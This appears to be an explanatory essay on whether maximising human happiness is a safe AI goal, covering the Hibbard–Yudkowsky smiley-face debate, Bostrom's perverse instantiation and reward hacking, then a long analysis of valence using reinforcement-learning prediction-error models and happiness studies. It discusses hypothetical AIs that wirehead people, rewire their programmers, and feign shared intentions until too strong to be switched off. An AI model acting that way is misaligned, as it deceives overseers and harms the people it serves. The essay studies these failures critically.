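# Is maximising human happiness a safe goal for an AI?

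## The proposal that an AI should maximise human happiness

A happiness maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose goal is to make humans as happy as possible. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed something close to it in 2001. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have debated the idea since then, mostly as an example of a goal that sounds kind but could have bad results.

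The arguments concern superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more capable than any person. The goal would do little harm in a weak machine. A program that can only tell jokes, for example, will make people happier by telling better jokes. A machine that could operate on brains or run a country's factories would have many more ways to make people happier, and its designers would have thought of only a few of them.

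### Utility functions and maximisers

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible state a number, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a robot police officer that sees a hitman aiming at a victim. The designers have given a value of 1.0 to the outcome in which nobody gets hurt, 0.8 to the one in which the hitman dies and the victim is unharmed, 0.2 to the reverse, and other values to the outcomes that involve wounds. With Hibbard's made-up probabilities, shooting at the hitman has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36, so the robot shoots. The robot judges outcomes only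 by the values its designers assigned, so its choice depends heavily on them.

Numbers of this kind can represent a surprisingly wide range of preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, then some utility function *u* represents them: the agent prefers gamble M to gamble L exactly when the expected value of *u* is higher for M. The conditions are

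- completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: an agent that ranks M at least as high as L, and L at least as high as K, also ranks M at least as high as K;
- continuity: if L lies between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L;
- independence: if the agent prefers M to L, mixing the same third gamble into both, in the same proportion, leaves the order unchanged.

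The theorem is about preferences, not feelings. A chess program can have a utility function and presumably feels nothing when it wins. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) likewise note in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that a very powerful machine need not be sentient to be good at reaching its goals. Valence is the usual term for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels at the moment a person has it. Warm water on cold hands has positive valence, and toothache has negative valence. Whether utility and valence rise together in humans is an empirical question.

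### Three things people call happiness

Anyone who wants to put happiness into a utility function has to decide what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) first distinguishes a state of mind from a life that goes well for the person living it. Within that division, three senses matter here.

"Happiness" can mean pleasant feeling, satisfaction with one's life, or getting what one wants. Hedonists about happiness take the first view and identify it with a person's balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, or valence added up over time. Life satisfaction is a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole. Getting what one wants is strictly a theory of well-being rather than of a state of mind, since a person's wish can come true without their knowing it.

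A person can easily have one of the three without another. An artist may suffer a great deal and still wholeheartedly endorse their life. Genghis Khan presumably got much of what he wanted, whatever his moods were like. Judgements of life satisfaction also depend on the standards people use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a whole country might report high satisfaction only because its citizens would accept anything short of agony.

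A maximiser would act differently under each definition of happiness. An AI that maximised reported life satisfaction could raise it by lowering everyone's standards. An AI that maximised the satisfaction of desires could, in Muehlhauser and Helm's example, rewire people so that their desires are fully satisfied while they lie quietly on the ground. They argue that this might be easier than building a utopia for people as they are. One person's preferences often contradict each other, so no world could satisfy them all, and different people's preferences conflict. Changing what people want would remove both difficulties. Most of the writers discussed below seem to mean pleasant feeling by happiness, though few say so.

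### Why the goal attracts people

Part of the proposal's appeal comes from moral philosophy. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone's happiness equally. By happiness they meant pleasure and the absence of pain. If they were right, an AI that maximises happiness does what morality requires. The proposal also has a technical appeal, because an AI built as a maximiser needs a single quantity to maximise and utilitarianism provides one.

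The obvious alternative to maximising happiness is a list of rules, like the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected this approach. He argued that rules are always ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", and hoped that a machine whose goal was human happiness would have no reason to look for them.

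By 2015 Hibbard had a more general defence of utilitarian ethics for machines. A utility function can represent any complete and transitive set of preferences among possible histories. This includes the preferences of someone who believes in rules, since the function can score a history lower for each rule the agent breaks in it. This is a good argument for utility functions, but it gives no special support to maximising happiness.

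### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Hibbard's 2001 plan had two stages. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into a much more intelligent machine as its innate emotion. That machine would learn to repeat behaviour that led to signs of happiness and avoid behaviour that led to signs of unhappiness. It would also learn to predict people's future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too. Hibbard called the intended result unconditional love for all humans.

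In the same article, Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to value people as a mother values her children, caring about each one and putting her energy where it is needed. His proposal was therefore not strictly a happiness maximiser, but it comes close, because the machine would seek as much reinforcement as it could get and would learn from signs of happiness as its reinforcement.

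Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, used the plan as an example of technical failure in a book chapter that he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. If the recogniser had learned from pictures of smiling people, it might also respond to a microscopic picture of a smiley face. If it did, a machine with advanced nanotechnology could get far more reinforcement by filling the galaxy with such pictures than by doing anything for human beings.

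In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because Yudkowsky had assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In an email that year, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any living person. He also complained that Yudkowsky had attacked an outdated design. In a 2004 version, one set of learning processes would keep updating the machine's model of human happiness, using people's agreement as reinforcement, and another set would learn how to act on it.

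Yudkowsky's fullest answer, the essay *Magical Categories* (Read the Sequences), makes two separate arguments. The first is about learning from examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort those images into "smile" and "not a smile" is 2 to the power of *that* number. Any set of training pictures is consistent with a vast number of these sortings. If the training set contains smiles, frowns, cats and a boat, then a rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits it as well as a rule that leaves them out. People find the second rule obvious because they already know what they want the machine to do.

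Yudkowsky illustrates this with the story of an army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He admits that he never found an original source for the story. The logical point holds without it, but the point is only that the training data don't guarantee that a learner will pick the right rule. Hibbard could fairly reply that a good learner might pick it anyway.

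Yudkowsky also argues that Hibbard's design would fail even with a perfect recogniser, one that accepts every real human smile and nothing else. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough, he writes, it would tear off a person's face, fix the muscles in a lasting smile and make copies. A more accurate recogniser would not prevent this, because the smiles are real. The revised design of 2004 has the same weakness, since a machine reinforced by human agreement could manufacture things that agree with it.

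Hibbard came to accept a version of the second argument. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he quotes his own 2001 proposal and writes that it might lead AI systems "to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". He credits the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with identifying the general problem. He proposes that the machine judge possible futures by the values people hold now, so that it gains nothing by changing those values later. He gave up the claim that recognising happiness correctly would be enough, but he did not concede that a superintelligence would mistake a molecular smiley for a face.

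### From smiles to electrodes

The smile in this dispute is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing one cares about. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) connects the smiley story to Goodhart's law, the social science principle that an indicator stops being a reliable measure of what people want once they make it their target. For example, when a school judges teachers by test results, they teach to the test. The same thing happens in reinforcement learning when a system finds a loophole that earns reward without doing the intended job, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

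The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a short series of examples to show why describing an AI's goal more carefully may not make it safe. John Danaher retells them in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). An AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If its designers forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is instead to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres and leaves them on. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI achieves the stated goal in a way its designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

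Each correction moves the target further inwards, from the face to the nerves behind it and then to the feeling itself. A paralysed face is no evidence of happiness, but a person with a working electrode in the right place may really feel pleasure, and someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters would have to explain what is wrong with that outcome. A programmer who objects that this was not the intended kind of happiness then has to define the intended kind. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Bostrom's point that no programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms. Any definition has to end in arithmetic and memory addresses. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky sketches how conversations about defining the goal tend to move from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to an instruction to do what the programmer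 means.

### Would a clever machine know better?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014), a mathematician and physicist at Wells College, argues that this scenario is incoherent. If a person seriously proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone to enjoy sitting in a jar, most people would doubt that person's sanity. Loosemore therefore questions why a machine with the same idea should be considered superintelligent.

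Loosemore's more careful argument is about fallibility. A superintelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts are imprecise, that it must cut its reasoning short for lack of time, and that its engineers can make mistakes. If the engineers told it that the drip plan was the product of such a mistake and it carried on anyway, it would believe itself infallible while knowing that it is fallible. Loosemore thinks the scenarios make sense only if the machine answers "I don't care."

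Bostrom argues that an AI could know what its programmers intended and still not do it. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", he writes in a passage that Danaher quotes for the IEET, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to follow the programmers' intentions. It could use its knowledge of those intentions to act as though it shared them until it was too strong for anyone to switch off. In *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such an AI to an excellent driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you want to go.

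The reply seems correct on this narrow point. A machine can doubt its conclusions and still have no reason to doubt its goal. If the goal is pleasure, the engineers' protest is strong evidence about what they intended but weak evidence that the drip will fail to produce pleasure. The machine would treat the protest as decisive only if its goal already referred to what the engineers want.

Loosemore suggests that the designers add code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had already considered this idea and objected that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that has to consult people before it acts would operate on their brains before consulting them. A check that must come before any action is different from a satisfaction score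 that the machine tries to raise. But somebody still has to build the check so that it constrains a machine cleverer than its builders, and the machine's understanding of the word "happiness" does not ensure that the check will work.

Loosemore makes a stronger point when he questions whether anyone will build the machine Bostrom describes, with one explicit goal and everything else subordinate to it. He noted that no general intelligence of that type existed, while there were about seven billion human beings, whose motives are many weak constraints that check each other. Petersen raises a related doubt. Nobody can write out a complex goal in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goal, and Petersen argues that this involves reasoning about the goal, so the machine's understanding would help shape it. Large language models give these doubts some support. Heylighen observes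 that they absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing, and concludes that the sharp separation of intelligence from values does not apply to them, though he accepts that reward hacking is a real problem.

So the disagreement is largely about whether a machine's goal is already fixed by the time it understands what people mean. If it is, Bostrom's reply is correct. Loosemore's objection makes such a machine seem less likely, but doesn't show that it would behave well.

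### Three ways to fail

The examples in this debate mix failures with different causes. The AI that makes molecular smileys or paralyses faces into smiles is maximising a proxy for happiness, and the result need not contain any happiness. The AI that implants electrodes may be producing real pleasure, but it sacrifices everything else that people value. If it pursued pleasure far enough, it would presumably abandon people and turn what it could reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

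Neither example covers the possibility that the state the AI maximises is unpleasant. Suppose the AI treats each human mind as a goal-directed system and pushes it to the state that the mind's own utility function ranks highest. No new thought or perception could then improve the person's state by that measure, and almost any would worsen it. If changes for the worse are what feel bad, the person might find every moment of thinking painful rather than feel happy.

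## The argument that a mind at maximum utility finds every thought unpleasant

Nobody appears to have published in full the argument that a perfectly satisfied mind would find thinking unpleasant. Parts of it turn up in machine learning, in economics and in online essays. Together they give an argument with four premises:

1. A human mind is goal-directed. It ranks its possible states and moves towards the ones it ranks higher.
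2. The AI puts the mind in its peak state, the state to which the mind's own utility function gives the highest number.
3. Any thought or perception moves the mind away from that state.
4. A move to lower utility feels unpleasant.

The conclusion is that a person in the peak state finds every thought and perception unpleasant.

A state here means everything going on in a mind at one moment, including what the person perceives, believes and feels. Suppose an AI has worked out how Ruth's mind ranks these states and has adjusted her brain to put her in the highest one, with a utility of 10. When she hears a dog bark outside, her mind leaves that state and its utility drops to 9. By premise 4, the drop feels bad. A memory of school or a wish to stretch her legs would have the same effect.

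The AI would have a reason to do this if its designers had treated "utility" as another word for "happiness". It would then regard Ruth's 10 as the best result it could get.

### Why the conclusion follows

The argument is valid. If 10 is the maximum utility and only one state reaches it, every other state has a lower utility. A new thought changes the mind's state, so for a mind at 10, any new thought lowers its utility and, by premise 4, feels unpleasant.

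However, if several states tie for the highest utility, the mind can move between them without losing utility, and those moves should feel neutral. If Ruth's utility depended only on being warm and knowing that her children were safe, she could think about chess all afternoon and stay at 10. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that thoughts lead to states with lower utility, not just to different ones. Whether that is true depends on how much a fully satisfied mind can still do without losing utility.

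The AI would not try to find Ruth a range of maximum-utility states in which she could still think, because a maximiser is indifferent between two states that both score 10, even if only one allows thought. If thinking lowers utility by a millionth of a unit, the maximiser picks the state without thinking.

Premise 1 is an idealisation, because what people choose can differ from what they enjoy. But the argument depends most heavily on premise 4. On the level view, valence depends on how good the present state is. The bark then takes Ruth from 10 to 9, which still feels wonderful, probably better than anything she felt before the AI arrived.

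The argument relies on the change view, which says that valence depends on whether things are getting better or worse, or going better or worse than expected. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, defines valence as a rate of change, so a system that holds steady has a valence near zero whatever its state. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) treats emotions as signals of changes in an agent's well-being.

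Even on the change view, being in the peak state doesn't hurt, but leaving it does. How bad Ruth's life becomes depends on how coming back feels and what she has learned to expect.

### Leaving the peak and coming back

In the simplest version of the change view, valence is the change in utility from one moment to the next. When the dog barks, Ruth's utility falls from 10 to 9 and she feels −1. When it returns to 10, she feels +1, so her total valence is zero.

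The changes in utility over any period add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, because everything in between cancels. If the AI raised Ruth's utility from 4 to the maximum of 10, the changes would total +6, whatever route she took, and her total could never go higher after that. If this took an afternoon and she lived another fifty years, she would have had all her net happiness by that evening.

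This would be a disappointing result for an AI trying to make her happy, but she wouldn't be miserable. Each thought hurts when it occurs, and recovering from it feels equally good, like coming in from the cold. Thoughts would make her life unpleasant overall only if returning to maximum utility felt less good than leaving it felt bad.

### Falling short of what the mind expected

Ruth might get no pleasure from returning to 10 if she had expected to return all along. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, makes this idea precise. An agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called reward. It also keeps an estimate, V, of total future reward, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its size, and one two steps later for 0.81.

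After each step the agent can compare what it got with what it had expected:

prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(next) is its new estimate of future reward, and V(now) is the estimate it had before the step. A positive error means things went better than expected. Learning algorithms use the error to correct V.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed that this number is the agent's happiness. They split it into "payout", which is the reward minus the reward the agent expected, and "good news", which is the change in what the agent expects from the future. In one of their examples, Mary is flying on a budget airline that charges for drinks, and a flight attendant gives her a free one. As she starts to drink it, she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive,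 but the news about her future is terrible, so on balance Mary is unhappy. If she had been sure from the start that the plane would crash, the announcement would have changed her expectations very little, and she could have been happy about the drink.

They rejected the simpler idea that happiness is reward. Adding the same positive amount to every reward leaves the agent with the same problem, because the best actions don't change. Yet under that definition the agent would be happier.

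To apply the formula to Ruth, let the reward at each step be the utility of her state. At the peak she gets 10 at every step and expects this to continue, so V is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ..., which adds up to 100. The prediction errors are then

- staying at the peak: 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0;
- having a thought worth 9: 9 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −1;
- returning to the peak: 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0.

Ruth finds it unpleasant to leave 10 but gets no pleasure from returning, because she had expected to be at 10 anyway. This version of the argument comes closest to establishing its conclusion.

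Higher rewards would not help her. If the AI added 1,000 to the reward at every step and Ruth came to expect it, V would be 10,100 and the thought would still come out at 1,009 + 9,090 − 10,100 = −1. Warning her would not help much. If Ruth learns one step ahead that the dog is about to bark, her estimate for the next step falls to 99, so she feels the loss early, as 10 + 0.9 × 99 − 100 = −0.9, and feels nothing when the dog barks.

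But Daswani and Leike explicitly set consciousness aside, and did not offer their definition as an account of how experiences feel. They equate *reward* with pleasure. In another of their examples, Alice joins a trial of a drug that gives intense pleasure and does lasting harm, without knowing whether she is getting the drug or a placebo. When the injection makes her feel marvellous, she is unhappy, because the pleasure is evidence that she is getting the drug. In their terms, Ruth at the peak has maximum pleasure and no happiness. Anyone who uses their formula to support premise 4 has to add the claim that prediction error is what makes a moment feel good or bad.

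### What happens when expectations adjust

So far Ruth has kept expecting 100 no matter how often a thought interrupts her. Suppose that one step in ten, at random, is a thought worth 9. If V stays fixed at 100, her errors average −0.1 per step for as long as she lives.

A result in *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) can be used to check the figure. As long as the agent's estimate stays fixed, the discounted sum of all future prediction errors equals the true value of the agent's situation minus the value the agent expects. Ruth's average reward is 9.9, so the true value of her situation is 99. She expects 100, so the sum is −1. An error of −0.1 at every step, discounted the same way, also adds up to −1.

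A mind that learns from experience would not go on expecting 100. Ruth's estimate would fall to 99, and her prediction errors would become

- an uninterrupted step: 10 + 0.9 × 99 − 99 = +0.1;
- a step with a thought: 9 + 0.9 × 99 − 99 = −0.9.

Nine moments in ten are now slightly pleasant because no thought came, and the tenth is unpleasant. The average is exactly zero. If Ruth had a thought worth 9 at every step, V would settle at 90 and each thought would feel neutral. With V fixed at 100, the same thoughts would each feel like −1.

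Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent that knows its world has an expected prediction error of zero, whatever policy it follows and whatever has happened to it so far. Only luck can make it happy or unhappy, and the effects of luck average to zero.

Lasting misery therefore requires expectations that stay at the maximum while the mind keeps falling short of it. The AI might cause this if great confidence in the future is part of the state that Ruth's mind ranks highest, because repeatedly forcing her brain back towards that state might keep restoring the confidence too. The four premises don't imply that it would.

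Expectations can also stay too high without anyone holding them there, if the mind compares what it gets with the best it could have got. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the reward an agent would collect if it always took the best action, even though the agent sometimes tries other actions to explore. Daswani and Leike prove that once this estimate is correct, an agent that follows any other policy has an average prediction error of zero or below. An algorithm called SARSA estimates the value of what the agent actually does, including its exploration, and a SARSA agent is happier on average by their definition. A perfectionist who knows exactly how well a day could have gone is much like the Q-learning agent.

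This applies to Ruth only if she could have avoided the thought. If she daydreams when she could have stayed at 10, the best available policy is worth 100, and a mind that works like Q-learning counts every daydream as a loss. But she can't stop the dog from barking. If one step in ten brings a bark whatever she does, the best policy is worth only 99, and her errors average zero again. The argument is therefore weaker for perceptions than for thoughts, at least in a mind that knows what it can control.

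These averages assume that a gain and a loss of the same size feel equally strong. People appear to weigh losses more heavily, and in one version of their model Daswani and Leike multiply losses by 1.7. If the same factor applied to Ruth's prediction errors, her average after relearning would be about −0.06 per step instead of zero. In the simplest version of the change view, going from 10 to 9 and back would give her a net happiness of −0.7. A person who went from 5 to 4 and back would have the same total, so the unhappiness comes from the fluctuation rather than from being at the peak.

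### When standing still is unpleasant

In all of these calculations, a mind that stays where it is and expects to stay there feels nothing. *Against Against Boredom*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a model in which such a mind could feel terrible. The post replies to *Utopic Nightmares*, which suggests that people in a technologically advanced future might edit boredom out of their minds.

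The agent in the model observes the world through sensors, estimates what state it is in, and tries to keep as many future states as possible within reach. V here is the number of reachable future states, not a sum of rewards. The agent's feeling is the rate at which V changes, so it enjoys gaining options and dislikes losing them. Eventually it may reach a point where no available step raises V. V then stops changing, and the feeling drops to zero.

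The post points out that the zero point is arbitrary. The agent's feeling could just as well be the rate of improvement plus a constant, c. At a motionless optimum the rate of improvement is zero, so only c remains. The agent then feels endless bliss if c is positive and suffers endlessly if c is negative, even though nothing is getting worse.

In the simplest version of the change view, with c set to −0.5, the bark feels like −1.5 to Ruth and the return feels like +0.5, for a total of −1 over two moments. If the dog had stayed quiet, two motionless moments would have felt like −0.5 each, which also totals −1. In this model Ruth suffers equally whether she thinks or not, so thinking is not what makes her life unpleasant. Only continual improvement of more than half a unit per moment would make her life pleasant.

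The post argues that c is strongly negative in humans, since boredom makes people suffer so much. It compares this to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse position to escape a minor peak and find a higher one. An animal that became uncomfortable whenever it stopped improving might leave a mediocre habitat and find a better one.

But boredom is weak evidence about the peak state. Someone bored in a waiting room is far from the maximum of their utility function, and the level view explains their discomfort just as well. The post calls the model a toy theory that its author doesn't exactly believe, and uses it to make a moral point. If people removed boredom, they would change c and feel better, but V would stay the same.

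The evolutionary explanation also has a problem. Brian Tomasik's essay *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, published on Reducing Suffering, cites his earlier result that adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour for a simple learning agent with a fixed lifespan. If animals were like that, one with a c of −0.5 and one with a c of +0.5 would behave identically, so natural selection would favour neither, and an observer could not tell them apart by their choices. In Tomasik's example, one could score a severe headache, a mild headache, no headache and pleasant music as −6, −2, −1 and 0, or as +1042, +1046, +1047 and +1048, and the order of preference would be the same.

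The constant could matter if bad feelings had a distinct function, such as prompting an animal to change course, while good feelings prompt it to carry on. Tomasik considers this idea but isn't satisfied with it, because dental patients feel pain even when they deliberately keep still. Some dissatisfaction might also be useful for learning. In a simulation study, *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) gave artificial agents a reward that also depended on their prior expectations and on comparisons. These agents were less happy but learned faster. This makes it plausible that people evolved to feel some discontent, but it doesn't show that the discontent would remain in a mind with nothing left to gain.

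Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, propose that happiness is the sum of elation and baseline mood. Elation depends on recent news about how well one's life will go, and it resembles prediction error. Baseline mood lasts longer, depends on a person's circumstances, and plays a similar role to c. At the peak there is no more good news to come, so Ruth's elation would fade, and how she felt between thoughts would depend on her baseline mood. Unlike a fixed constant, baseline mood can improve, and an AI able to rewire a brain could presumably improve it a great deal.

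### Can maximum happiness be unpleasant?

An obvious objection is that the argument contradicts itself. The AI's goal was to make people as happy as possible. If Ruth finds every thought unpleasant, she isn't as happy as possible, so the AI has failed. A superintelligent machine would notice this.

The objection succeeds for an AI that measures felt valence. Such an AI would detect Ruth's −1 whenever the dog barked and would look for something better. If valence is prediction error, it could lower her expectations. With V fixed at 80, an uninterrupted step feels like 10 + 72 − 80 = +2 and a thought worth 9 feels like 9 + 72 − 80 = +1, so every thought is pleasant. Daswani and Leike make the general point that an agent is happy at every step if its estimate stays below anything its world could deliver. They add that such an agent would not take any sensible actions, but this might not trouble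 an AI that was looking after all of Ruth's needs. This future could be alarming for other reasons, but thinking would not make Ruth suffer.

The objection fails against an AI that mistakes utility for happiness. Kimball and Willis stress that utility reflects what people choose, not how they feel. An AI that inferred Ruth's utility function from her choices and then maximised it would record a perfect score. Even if the AI knew she was miserable, it would count this as a failure only if her misery lowered the score.

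Designers could easily confuse utility with happiness, as economists often have. According to Kimball and Willis, the dominant hypothesis in work linking the two is that felt happiness equals the utility a person is getting at that moment, a habit they trace back to Jeremy Bentham. *Are wireheads happy?*, by Yvain, warns that maximising utility in the sense of what people choose may not maximise happiness, and that the two might not correlate at all if an AI without common sense did the maximising. A commenter replied that Yvain had confused this kind of utility with the pleasure or good that utilitarians want to increase, and Yvain accepted the criticism. A programmer who made the same mistake when writing an AI's goal might not find out in time to correct it.

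A better version of the objection applies even to an AI that maximises utility. Ruth presumably cares how she feels. If two states are alike except that she feels miserable in one and cheerful in the other, she prefers the cheerful one, so the miserable one cannot be her peak state. An AI that found the top of her utility function would have found a state with a good baseline mood, in which a dog's bark would make a pleasant day only slightly less pleasant.

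Part of the answer is that people care about other things besides feeling good. Kimball and Willis observe that people often knowingly give up a pleasant state of mind for some other goal, day after day and without regret. They treat baseline mood as one good among many, like health or entertainment. But this answer works only when people have to choose between goods. Someone who takes a stressful job for the money would rather have the money without the stress, and an AI with full control over a brain could often provide both the pleasant state of mind and the other good.

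The AI might also get Ruth's utility function wrong. Kimball and Willis point out that nobody can buy a good mood directly, and that many people don't know which of the things they can buy would produce one. Ruth's past choices may therefore be poor evidence of how much she would give for a better mood. An AI that relied on them could mistake her ignorance for indifference and build a "peak" in which her mood hardly counts. Ruth could be miserable there, but premise 2 would be false, because the AI would have maximised a poor estimate of her utility. This failure would have the same cause as the smiling faces. The argument works as stated only if Ruth's true utility function gives little weight to how she feels, or if no state could combine a lasting good mood with everything else she wants.

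## Whether pleasantness depends on how good things are or on how they change

According to premise 4, a move to lower utility feels unpleasant. This is a stronger claim than it may look, because an experience can get worse without becoming bad. Hardly anyone would call a bath unpleasant because it had cooled from perfect to lovely.

The zero point separates experiences that are good to have from those that are bad to have. A rough test is whether a person would rather have the experience or sleep through it, leaving aside what comes afterwards. Most people would choose to have the cooling bath but sleep through the dentist's drill.

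On the level view, the zero point is some fixed degree of goodness, and any state above it feels good however long it lasts. On the change view, the zero point is where nothing is changing, or where a person gets exactly what they expected.

On the level view, Ruth would therefore feel wonderful throughout a year at 10, whereas on the change view the feeling would soon mostly fade. The views also differ about someone stuck at 1, who on the change view should feel all right after a while because nothing is getting worse. This second case makes the views easier to test, because nobody has ever been held at maximum utility, but many people have lived for years with something steadily bad.

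Feelings could depend both on how good things are and on how they change. Premise 4 would then depend on how large a drop has to be to take a person below zero.

### Progress towards a goal

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier set out a well-known version of the change view in 1990. They think people pursue goals much as a thermostat controls temperature, by sensing the current state, comparing it with a target and acting to close the gap. The goals can be as small as picking up a glass of water or as large as being a good parent.

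Carver and Scheier added a second loop that monitors the first. It compares how fast the gap is closing with a standard, which is the rate the person needs or expects. Progress above the standard feels good, progress below it feels bad, and progress that matches it feels neutral. A student who is two pages from the end of a thesis but has written nothing all week may feel worse than one who has a hundred pages to go but is writing quickly. In the theory, a bad feeling prompts more effort on the goal, and a good one lets the person ease off and attend to something else.

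At 10, Ruth has no gap left, so her rate of progress is zero. If her standard for that rate is also zero, she feels neutral. Any higher standard makes staying at 10 unpleasant, like the negative constant in the LessWrong model of boredom. Carver and Scheier allow standards to shift with experience, so hers might fall to zero.

They also point out that some goals have no end point. Someone who wants to travel across Europe or bring up children well is achieving the goal all along. If Ruth's mind ranks that kind of activity highest, the mistake is in premise 2, which puts her in one best state when she wanted a good sequence of states.

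### Small wins and losses

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, used money to test whether pleasantness depends on how things change. They gave 26 participants £20 each, put them in a brain scanner and offered them 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants answered "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a slider between "very unhappy" and "very happy". They made money on average but didn't get happier. Their mean rating was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be chance.

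The equation that best described the ratings was

happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

where each sum runs over all the choices j up to the present one, t. The terms are

- CR, the sure amount, if the player took it;
- EV, the average payout of the gamble, if the player gambled;
- RPE, the reward prediction error, which is what the gamble paid minus its average payout;
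- γ, a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 that makes older events count for less;
- w₀, a constant, and w₁ to w₃, the weights of the three kinds of event, all fitted to each player separately.

The average γ was 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago had 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. A high expectation therefore made players happier while they waited, but lowered their happiness by more than that when the result came in. A result of £0 cheered up a player who might have lost £2 and disappointed one who might have won £2. On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variance in a player's ratings.

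Rutledge and his colleagues got similar results from 22 people who could see their running total throughout, from 21 who learned the outcomes of only half their gambles, and from 18,420 unpaid players of a phone game. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues repeated the study in 2021, and FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists their attempt as successful. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026) again found positive weights for sure rewards, expected values and prediction errors in both of its experiments.

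These results show that expectations affect how people feel, but not that prediction errors are all that matters. Daswani and Leike fitted three models to the phone data. Their own model, which defines happiness as prediction error, had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for the equation above and 0.59 for a model that defines happiness as cumulative reward. They call the comparison inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so rewards and prediction errors were nearly equal. In the experiment that hid half of the outcomes, prediction errors explained slightly more of the variance than plain rewards did, with a median of 43% compared with 39%.

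The sure amounts are another difficulty for a pure change view. If a player took a sure £1 at every turn, the faded sum 1 + 0.61 + 0.37 + ... would settle at 2.56, and happiness would stay at w₀ + 2.56w₁ for as long as the game lasted. This looks like a level effect. A defender of the change view could reply that the offers varied, with a sure gain on some turns and nothing or a sure loss on others, so a sure £1 was good news when it appeared. The experiment never held the offer constant long enough to resolve this.

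The effect of a prediction error on happiness also depends on what the error is about. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would give if it won, which was set at random each time, but players had to learn from experience which car usually won. A surprising win therefore helped them predict the next race, but an unusually large prize did not. Their happiness followed the surprise about winning much more closely than the surprise about points, even though they were told to collect as many points as possible.

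This is a problem for premise 4, which ties bad feeling to any loss of utility. If the result holds generally, a dog's bark would bother Ruth only to the extent that it changed her expectations of the future. But the players may have cared more about winning races than about points, in which case points were a poor measure of their utility.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

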